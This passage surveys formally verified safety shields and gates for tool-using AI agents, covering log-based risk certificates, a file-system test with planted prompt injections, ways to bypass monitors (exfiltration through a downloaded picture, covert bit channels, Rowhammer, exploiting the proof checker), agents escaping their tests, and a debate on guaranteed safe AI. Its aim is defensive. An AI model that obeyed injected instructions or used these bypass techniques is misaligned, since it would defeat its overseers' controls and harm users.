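This calculation is worst-case value iteration, the probabilistic counterpart of the safety games for finite models. An agent's risk can't exceed the result even if the agent remembers everything or chooses at random, because its risk at each step is an average over permitted actions, which is never greater than the maximum.

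*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) applies this to language-model agents. The full state of such an agent includes its entire transcript, so the paper replaces it with a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as "the agent may write files", "it is inside a protected directory" and "an irreversible call has run". Ten such facts give at most 1,024 states. The actions are types of tool call, including HALT, which hands control to a person and ends the run safely.

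The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- The chosen facts and the action determine the probabilities of the next state, and nothing else in the transcript changes them (the Markov assumption).
- Harm is permanent, so a run that has reached an unsafe state counts as unsafe for good.
- HALT always works.
- The tools respond in the same way whichever agent calls them.

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs of past runs. They also need a list of the possible next states for each call. The list may include states that never occur, but the guarantee fails if it leaves out a state that can occur.

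### From logs to a certificate

Each combination of a state and an action is a row of the model. Suppose a row has *k* possible outcomes and *n* logged samples, the model has *R* rows, and the developer accepts a probability δ that the estimates are misleading. Baheri and Wei surround each estimated distribution with a set of all the distributions within a distance β of it, where

β = √((2/*n*) ln((2ᵏ − 2) *R* / δ)).

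The distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true distribution of every row lies inside its set.

For two outcomes, 100 rows, 1,000 samples per row and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln((2² − 2) × 100 / 0.05) = ln 4,000 ≈ 8.29, so β = √(2 × 8.29 / 1,000) ≈ 0.129. With two outcomes, an error in one probability causes an equal and opposite error in the other, so each is wrong by at most β/2, or 6.4 percentage points. If harm is listed as a possible outcome of a call but never occurred in 1,000 samples, the calculation must still allow for a 6.4 per cent risk. Over ten such calls in a row, the upper bound on the risk of at least one harm could reach 49 per cent. Reducing the margin to 1 percentage point takes about 41,500 samples per row.

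The agent chose which calls to make, and this can bias the samples. For example, if it gave up on a tool as soon as the tool failed, averaging all the logged samples would distort the estimate. Baheri and Wei therefore fix the number of samples for each row before they look at the log, and use exactly that many, starting with the first. If a row has too few, they assume the worst outcome on its list.

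The value iteration then takes the worst permitted action and the worst distribution in each set. To find this distribution, it moves a probability of up to β/2 from the least dangerous outcomes to the most dangerous one. With confidence 1 − δ, the resulting value *V̄* is an upper bound on the probability that any agent obeying the shield causes harm during the task. The developer can replace the language model without repeating the calculation.

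An algorithm also chooses the shield. It starts by permitting every action, then forbids one at a time until *V̄* is within the accepted risk. It gives priority to forbidding actions that the task rarely needs and whose removal lowers the risk a lot. The algorithm always reaches an acceptable shield, because a shield that permits only HALT has zero risk. It can use the same logs that support the certificate, since the sets of distributions don't depend on the shield.

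Baheri and Wei checked the method on a 49-cell grid whose true probabilities they knew. From 12,000 logged runs, it certified a risk of at most 7.2 per cent, while the true worst-case risk was 0.9 per cent. Over 100 new sets of logs at each of two sample sizes, the true risk never exceeded the certified one. But the shield was stricter than necessary, forbidding 50.5 per cent of the available actions, compared with 25.5 per cent if it could have used all the samples.

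### Seven controllers behind one shield

Baheri and Wei then built a small file system in which an agent has to make an authorised change. Their logs came from 4,000 runs of a competent scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. A shield based only on the observed frequencies gave the unseen dangers a probability of zero, so it permitted every action and certified that there was no risk. An adversarial agent behind this shield caused harm every time. The robust shield forbade 4.2 per cent of the available actions, and the same adversary caused no harm behind it.

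The robust shield's certified risk rounds to zero. The margins on uncertain outcomes are several percentage points, so the risk could hardly be this low unless almost none of the permitted calls could lead towards harm. In this test, the guarantee therefore seems to depend more on the human-written lists of possible outcomes than on the frequencies in the logs.

The same shield then guarded seven controllers, which were the scripted agent and three small Qwen2.5 language models, each at two settings for randomness. Each controller ran 150 times. In 39 of the 150 runs, a file contained a planted instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. These are the results for the scripted agent and for the models at the setting without randomness:

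| Controller | Unsafe runs, no shield | Unsafe runs, shield | Success, no shield | Success, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The largest model caused harm only when attacked, and without a shield, 31 of the 39 attacks succeeded. The shield stopped these attacks by blocking only the deletions. The 3-billion-parameter model tended to change permissions before it had confirmation. It did better with the shield because, when the shield blocked this call and prompted it again, it went back for the confirmation. The smallest model always began with a forbidden call and never completed the task, so its 150 safe runs are weak evidence that the shield can handle a capable agent.

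None of the 1,050 shielded runs, 150 for each of seven controllers, had an unsafe outcome, but the true rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no unsafe outcome in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent at *p* = 2 per cent for 150 runs and at *p* = 0.29 per cent for 1,050. So, with 95 per cent confidence, each controller's rate is at most 2 per cent, and the average over all seven is at most 0.29 per cent. The average would be about that high if one controller had a rate of 2 per cent and the other six had a rate of zero. These limits apply only to the tested controllers and this mix of attacks, whereas the certificate covers every agent behind the shield if its assumptions hold.

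### Testing the Markov assumption

The most doubtful assumption is that a few yes-or-no facts capture everything in the history that affects the next outcome. Baheri and Wei test this by grouping the logged calls in each row according to the state before the current one. If the facts are sufficient, the outcomes should have the same distribution in every group. They found no significant difference in any of the 160 rows for the grid or the 15 for the file system. When they removed the fact that records whether the agent has confirmation, 4 of 7 rows failed, so the test can detect at least one serious omission.

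The test can't show that nothing is missing. It covers only rows with enough data and goes back only one state, so it may not detect an effect of something that happened ten calls earlier. If Baheri and Wei also group the calls by the previous action, no row of the grid has enough data to test.

A developer can allow for some dependence on the history instead of assuming there is none. If the distribution of outcomes in a row can vary by at most η with the history, measured by the same distance as β, the certified risk for a task of *T* steps rises by at most *T*η/2. To keep the extra risk of a ten-step task to at most 5 percentage points, η can be no more than 0.01. The largest difference measured in the file system was 0.08, which chance could easily produce, since shuffled data gave differences of up to 0.20 in 95 per cent of cases. But the test is too noisy to confirm that the real dependence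 is below 0.01, so the developer has to justify that limit from knowledge of how the tools work.

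## What the proofs assume and how they can fail in use

A proof about an envelope shows that if certain assumptions hold, nothing the agent does can cause a violation. When a verified envelope fails in use, either an assumption was false or the software that checked the proof was faulty.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) gives the example of an agent that a security firm uses to look for weaknesses in a client's websites. Under a typical letter of engagement, the agent may test every subdomain of example.com, but only with GET and HEAD requests, which normally read from a site without changing it. It may send at most 10,000 requests, and its reports may go only to the firm's dashboard. The researchers proved in Lean that every run their monitor allows complies with a contract that sets such limits, even if a malicious web page has taken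 control of the agent. The firm can rely on this result only if the monitor sees every request, the contract matches the letter, and the software and hardware work as the proof assumes.

### Effects that bypass the shield

Complete mediation requires every effect to pass through the shield. Moon and Varshney list several ways this requirement can fail, including direct calls from Python code, libraries written in other languages, and network access that the surrounding system leaves open.

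Such a gap can be hard to notice. Suppose the testing agent has a tool that turns its report into a PDF and downloads any picture the report links to. The agent includes a picture address that belongs to an attacker and ends with a stolen password. The monitor receives a request to write a report and permits it. When the tool downloads the picture, it sends the password to the attacker.

The rules a monitor can enforce also depend on where it runs. A monitor inside the operating system can detect which computer the agent contacts, but David and colleagues point out that it can't read the type of an encrypted web request. It therefore can't distinguish a permitted GET from a forbidden POST, which can change data. A monitor that enforces this rule has to read requests before they are encrypted, but a program could bypass it by opening its own connection. An engineer can use both positions by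 having the operating system block every connection that doesn't come from the monitor, while the monitor checks the requests.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under test had reached real systems outside their tests. These incidents show that isolation can have gaps even when experienced engineers set it up. The test environments were not formally verified, so the incidents don't show that a proof about an envelope was wrong.

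Evidence for complete mediation has to come from inspection and attempts to bypass the shield. Making a bypass useless also helps. If only the gate holds the password for the payment service, an agent that reaches the service by another route still can't pay anyone. Ciliberto and colleagues apply this principle in their travel contract, where the passport's contents never reach the agent. Both parties can also confirm that the Airlock is the version they agreed on by using remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of which program is running.

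Even with complete mediation, permitted actions can carry information. Suppose the testing agent knows a secret 256-bit key, and an attacker controls the website it is testing. By choosing between two permitted pages, the agent can send one bit with each request, so it needs 256 requests to reveal the key, or only 26 if it can choose among 1,024 pages. Every request complies with the contract, and David and colleagues exclude hidden messages and signals in the timing of requests from their guarantee. The simplest protection is to keep such secrets from the agent.

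### Rules that are wrong or empty

The letter of engagement permits tests on "all subdomains of example.com". Some of these subdomains may lead to computers that belong to another company, such as one that delivers the client's web pages. David and colleagues point out that a formal rule has to settle whether the agent may test those computers. Lean would accept the proof whichever answer an engineer wrote into the contract.

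Formalizing a rule often reveals problems in the written version. Jiang and colleagues had to correct parts of their specification for agent memory when they translated it into Lean. They also list ten differences between the Lean model and the design in their paper, so readers can judge whether the differences matter.

When a language model writes the specification, it may just describe what the code does. A proof will then succeed whether or not the code is safe. For example, if a gate permits payments to anyone, the rule "payments go to recipients that the gate permits" is true but doesn't restrict who gets paid.

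Moon and Varshney tried to prevent this in the pipeline that produced their PocketFlow proofs. A language model first reads the source code and describes the interface. The step that derives the safety properties receives only this description and a human-approved template. Later steps have access to the code but can't weaken the properties. Moon and Varshney argue that the properties therefore can't contain any information about the code that isn't already in the description, the template or the model's weights. The weights may hold such information, because PocketFlow has been public since 2024 and the model may have seen its code in training.

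Each specification then has to pass three checks before the final proof attempt:

- Dafny must be able to read the specification and find no type errors within 30 seconds.
- The pipeline removes nearly everything from the inductive invariant and deletes the steps of the proof. Verification must now fail, because a specification that still passes demands almost nothing.
- A language model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof file. Verification must fail again.

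An empty rule still got through. One of the two workflows looked up documents to answer questions, but the template had no field for retrieved documents. When Moon and Varshney let the model see the code while it derived the properties, it noticed the mismatch and left the corresponding field of the template unused. A simplified version of the problem looks like this:

```dafny
predicate Safe(s: State) {
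  forall p :: p in s.filesRead ==> InWorkspace(p)
}

predicate Step(s: State, a: Action, s': State) {
  match a
  case Retrieve(d) => s' == s.(documents := s.documents + [d])
  case Stop        => s' == s
}
```

The list `filesRead` starts empty, and no step adds to it. The condition that every file on the list is in the workspace therefore holds only because the list is empty. Dafny accepts the proof, even though the agent could retrieve any document.

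The three checks missed this because they tested only the part of the proof about the program's bookkeeping. The altered versions failed there, as they should, but nobody tested whether the rule about files restricted anything. When the model derived the properties without seeing the code, it used the file field to represent documents, so the rule did restrict documents.

This is some evidence for hiding the code, but it comes from only four runs on two workflows. Hiding the code made little difference in the other workflow, where the template fitted. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each rule applies to something in at least one state the system can reach. The example above would fail this check because `filesRead` is empty in every reachable state. An engineer could also delete the workspace test from the gate and run the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the rule doesn't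 depend on the test.

Neither check can detect a missing rule. If the shop forgets to limit refunds, the proof of its other rules will still succeed, and those rules may all be meaningful. People who know the business have to review the list of rules and test it on past cases.

### When the world departs from the model

A vehicle's model includes an assumption about how accurate its sensors are. In the earlier braking example, a car driving at 20 m/s needed 54.35 m to accelerate for half a second and then stop. Suppose the wall is 50 m away, but a faulty sensor adds 10 m to every reading. The shield receives a reading of 60 m and allows the car to accelerate, after which the car can no longer stop before the wall.

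ModelPlex's test of the physics wouldn't detect this fault, because it checks the change between two readings, and a 10 m error in both cancels out. A second sensor that works on a different principle could reveal the fault, provided the two don't fail together.

Timing can fail even when every reading is exact. Suppose the wall is 55 m away, so the shield correctly permits half a second of acceleration, but the computer is busy and the next decision comes after 0.8 seconds. By then the car has travelled 16.64 m and reached 21.6 m/s. It needs another 46.66 m to stop but has only 38.36 m, so it hits the wall at about 9 m/s, or 33 km/h. A separate timer that applies the brakes when a decision is late would prevent this crash, but the timer then becomes part of the trusted base.

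Software gates have a similar problem when other programs can change the records. A gate might check that an account is active and approve a payment, but then an employee freezes the account before the payment runs. The gate's decision was correct for the records it read. The database can prevent the error by checking the account and making the payment as one indivisible operation.

A tool can also change after someone models it. If a hotel's booking service introduces a cleaning fee, a model in which the charge never exceeds the quoted price becomes false, and any budget guarantees proved from it may fail. A gate can compare each receipt with the model and stop when they disagree, but by then the hotel has charged the fee. Models built from logs also depend on the Markov assumption.

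A more conservative model makes such failures less likely but shrinks the envelope, and no margin protects against an effect missing from the model.

### Where verified systems had bugs

The best evidence about failures in verified code comes from the study of 16 bugs mentioned earlier. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that coordinate several computers. They found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, and others were in the specifications and the verification tools.

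In one of the systems, a client could send data containing characters that the server read as a separate command. In another case, the program that managed the proofs could report success when the solver had crashed. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool that focuses on the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

These results support verification, since the proved parts held up. They also show where to look for faults in an agent's gate. In PocketFlow, the code that turns a language model's text into a typed action is in the same position as the faulty connecting code, and an attacker can influence the text it receives. Developers should therefore test this code with malformed and hostile input, even if they have thoroughly verified the gate behind it.

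The PocketFlow proof also leaves out the compiler, Python's runtime, the operating system and the hardware. Software can interfere with hardware through an attack called Rowhammer, in which a program accesses some rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. An agent that can run its own code might try this against a gate on the same machine, so it is safer to run the gate on a separate one.

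### A proof that reaches the machine code

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published a proof that removes the compiler from this list for libsignal. Libsignal is the reference implementation of the protocol that the messaging apps Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages use to encrypt messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) verifies key security properties of the compiled program, the instructions that an Arm processor executes. If the compiler had introduced an error that broke one of these properties, the proof would have failed.

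The properties include authentication, forward secrecy and post-compromise security. Forward secrecy keeps old messages secret if an attacker later steals a key. Post-compromise security makes new messages secret again after an attacker has had temporary access.

The Signal proof has the same structure as the refinement proofs for agent frameworks. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the team first defined in Lean how the processor's instructions, its memory and Linux processes behave. People and AI agents then wrote specifications for the cryptographic code. The team used about 1.2 million lines of Lean to check the reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million to show that the machine instructions meet the specifications.

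Agents based on Google's Gemini models wrote the proofs, and Lean's kernel had to accept each one. The trusted definitions and specifications come to about 26,000 lines, or one for every 250 lines of proof. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that experts reviewed every specification and that the verification took four weeks. DeepMind's researchers say such work has taken expert teams years in the past.

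To test whether the method could recognise bad code, the team put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the program. The system proved that both altered versions were insecure. This is a better test than inserting mistakes into a proof, because it shows that the specification excludes real faults. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), quoting *WIRED*, reports that the team found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of the protocol it examined.

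EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the team verified a small program built around libsignal for conversations between two people, not the whole library. The result therefore does not show that Signal as a whole is secure. The proof also assumes that the low-level cryptographic components work as specified, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. Tom's Hardware observes that this sort of proof probably wouldn't catch code added to the app to copy every message before encryption. Copying messages this way would be a failure of complete mediation.

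Two other projects give an idea of the work involved:

| Project | Verified code | Lean proof | Lines of Lean per line of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library | 16,700 lines of Rust | 237,000 lines | 14 |
| SafeJIT, on a RISC-V processor | 6,500 lines of C | 221,000 lines | 34 |
| SafeJIT, on an x86-64 processor | the same C program | 264,000 lines | 41 |

The SymCrypt proof, described in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), covers a mathematical model that a tool extracts from the Rust source, so it assumes that the tool and the Rust compiler are correct. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a program that generates machine code while other software runs, and its proof extends down to the processor's instructions. The programs are too different for an exact comparison, but judging by the figures, a proof about machine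 code seems to be a few times as long as one about a model of the source. A gate of 1,000 lines might then need around 40,000 lines of Lean for each type of processor, which is a small fraction of the length of the Signal proof.

Proving a gate written in Python correct down to the machine code would take far more work, because the proof would have to include the Python interpreter. A gate that needs such a proof is better written in a language that compiles directly to machine code.

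DeepMind's team concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Most of the team's effort went into specifications, even though cryptographers have spent decades defining what a secure protocol is. Nobody has done comparable work on the rules of a shop or a hospital.

### Faults in the proof checker

Some commands in Lean let a user skip the kernel to save time. One of them, `native_decide`, runs a compiled program and accepts its answer as true.

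The proof in *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026), which took about 478,000 processor-hours, relies on this command. According to the paper, if the computer used a compiled library left over from an earlier build, a false result could enter the proof as an axiom that looks like any other. As a precaution, the researchers repeated a small sample of the calculations with a slower method that doesn't use the compiled library. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, doesn't accept proofs that use the command.

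An engineer proving a gate safe can avoid this risk by forbidding such shortcuts and having Lean list every axiom the proof depends on. The risk is greater when the agent supplies the proofs, because a hostile agent, unlike the engineer, has a reason to exploit a bug in the checker and can try again with every call.

### Three trusted bases compared

The next table compares the car's envelope from the KeYmaera X proofs, the PocketFlow gate, and the Airlock, which requires a proof with every call. Each entry is something that has to be right but that the safety proof doesn't establish.

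| Assumption | Vehicle envelope | Verified gate | Proof with every call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The formula for a collision | The permitted files and tools, and the step limit | The clauses and the goal of the contract |
| Model of the world | Equations of motion, minimum braking, longest time between decisions | The real effect of each recorded event | Every possible outcome of every tool |
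| Facts at run time | Sensor readings within their stated error | Conversion of the model's text into a typed action | The recorded state, including experts' verdicts |
| Complete mediation | Every command to the engine, brakes and steering passes through the shield | No tool or library reaches files or the network by another route | The agent can't leave its sandbox |
| Code and machine | The shield's program and compiler (unless a further proof covers them, as in VeriPhy), its timing, the processor | Connecting code, Dafny's compiler, Python, operating system, processor | The Airlock's program, operating system, processor |
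| Proof checker | KeYmaera X and the solver it uses for arithmetic | Dafny and its solver | Lean's kernel, which reads proofs from an untrusted agent |

The table includes no assumptions about the agent, which is the main advantage of all three designs. The largest uncertainty differs between them, and for a car it is the physical model. PocketFlow's gate has almost no physical model, so most of the uncertainty is about whether it can be bypassed. The Airlock needs a model of every service the agent uses, and the companies that run those services may change them without notice.

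### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend these methods from brakes and payments to the most dangerous things advanced AI might do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI system come with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm.

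Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make a bolder claim in *Provably Safe Systems*, whose subtitle calls such systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). They argue that testing can't control a system much more intelligent than its testers, but that even such a system can't do what a proof shows to be impossible. AI systems could search for the proofs and a simple program could check them, so people wouldn't have to find or understand the proofs themselves.

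Dickson (2024) replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs concern symbols, and that nobody can describe the relevant parts of the world in symbols accurately enough. For example, a machine that makes DNA to order can have a gate that refuses every sequence on a list of known dangers, and an engineer can prove that the gate does this. But the gate's purpose is to prevent harm to people, and predicting whether a new sequence is harmful would require a model of how it behaves in cells, bodies and populations. Biologists don't have such a model, and nobody could measure all the starting conditions it would need.

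The same difficulty arises with social harms. No formula exists for whether a message will deceive its reader, because that depends on what the reader knows and believes.

Ammann, who worked with Dalrymple on the original proposal, answered the critics in January 2025 in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argued that the approach doesn't need a complete model of the world. A model can cover one domain and include uncertainty, and the guarantee is always relative to that model.

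The vehicle proofs support this reply. The model of a car in front of a wall leaves out the driver, the weather and the engine, but its bounds on braking and reaction time are enough for the proof. A cautious model works when people know a useful bound. If the only safe assumption about a new DNA sequence is that it could do anything, the shield has to refuse all new sequences. This would be safe, and might be the right policy for some machines, but it would stop the research the machine is for.

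Work in 2026 has largely settled a different part of the dispute, which is whether the proofs take too much human labour to write. Moon and Varshney note that Dalrymple and colleagues had identified writing specifications and proofs as a bottleneck. Two years later, language models wrote both for PocketFlow, and DeepMind's agents produced millions of lines of proof for Signal in weeks. Tegmark and Omohundro were right to expect that AI would find proofs that people only need to check.

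The critics' main argument still holds despite this progress. DeepMind could describe an Arm processor accurately because engineers designed it to follow a published manual, but there is no such manual for a road, a cell or a customer. Even the highway simulator in the KeYmaera X study did not follow its own written specification, and making proofs easier to produce would not have fixed that.

Engineers can partly work around the missing models by controlling an action that leads to harm instead of the harm itself. For example, an engineer can prove that a gate sends no order to a DNA laboratory without a biologist's approval, even though nobody can prove that an agent will never help to cause an epidemic. Moon and Varshney take this approach when they list stolen model weights, irreversible payments and tampering with monitoring systems as dangers that a gate could prevent. Each of these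 dangers requires the agent to act through an interface that people control.

This evidence does not establish that proof is the only path. An agent that can talk to people may persuade one of them to do what the gate blocks, and the biologist may approve an order because of a convincing but false explanation from the agent. Moon and Varshney themselves recommend combining verified gates with safety training and adversarial testing.
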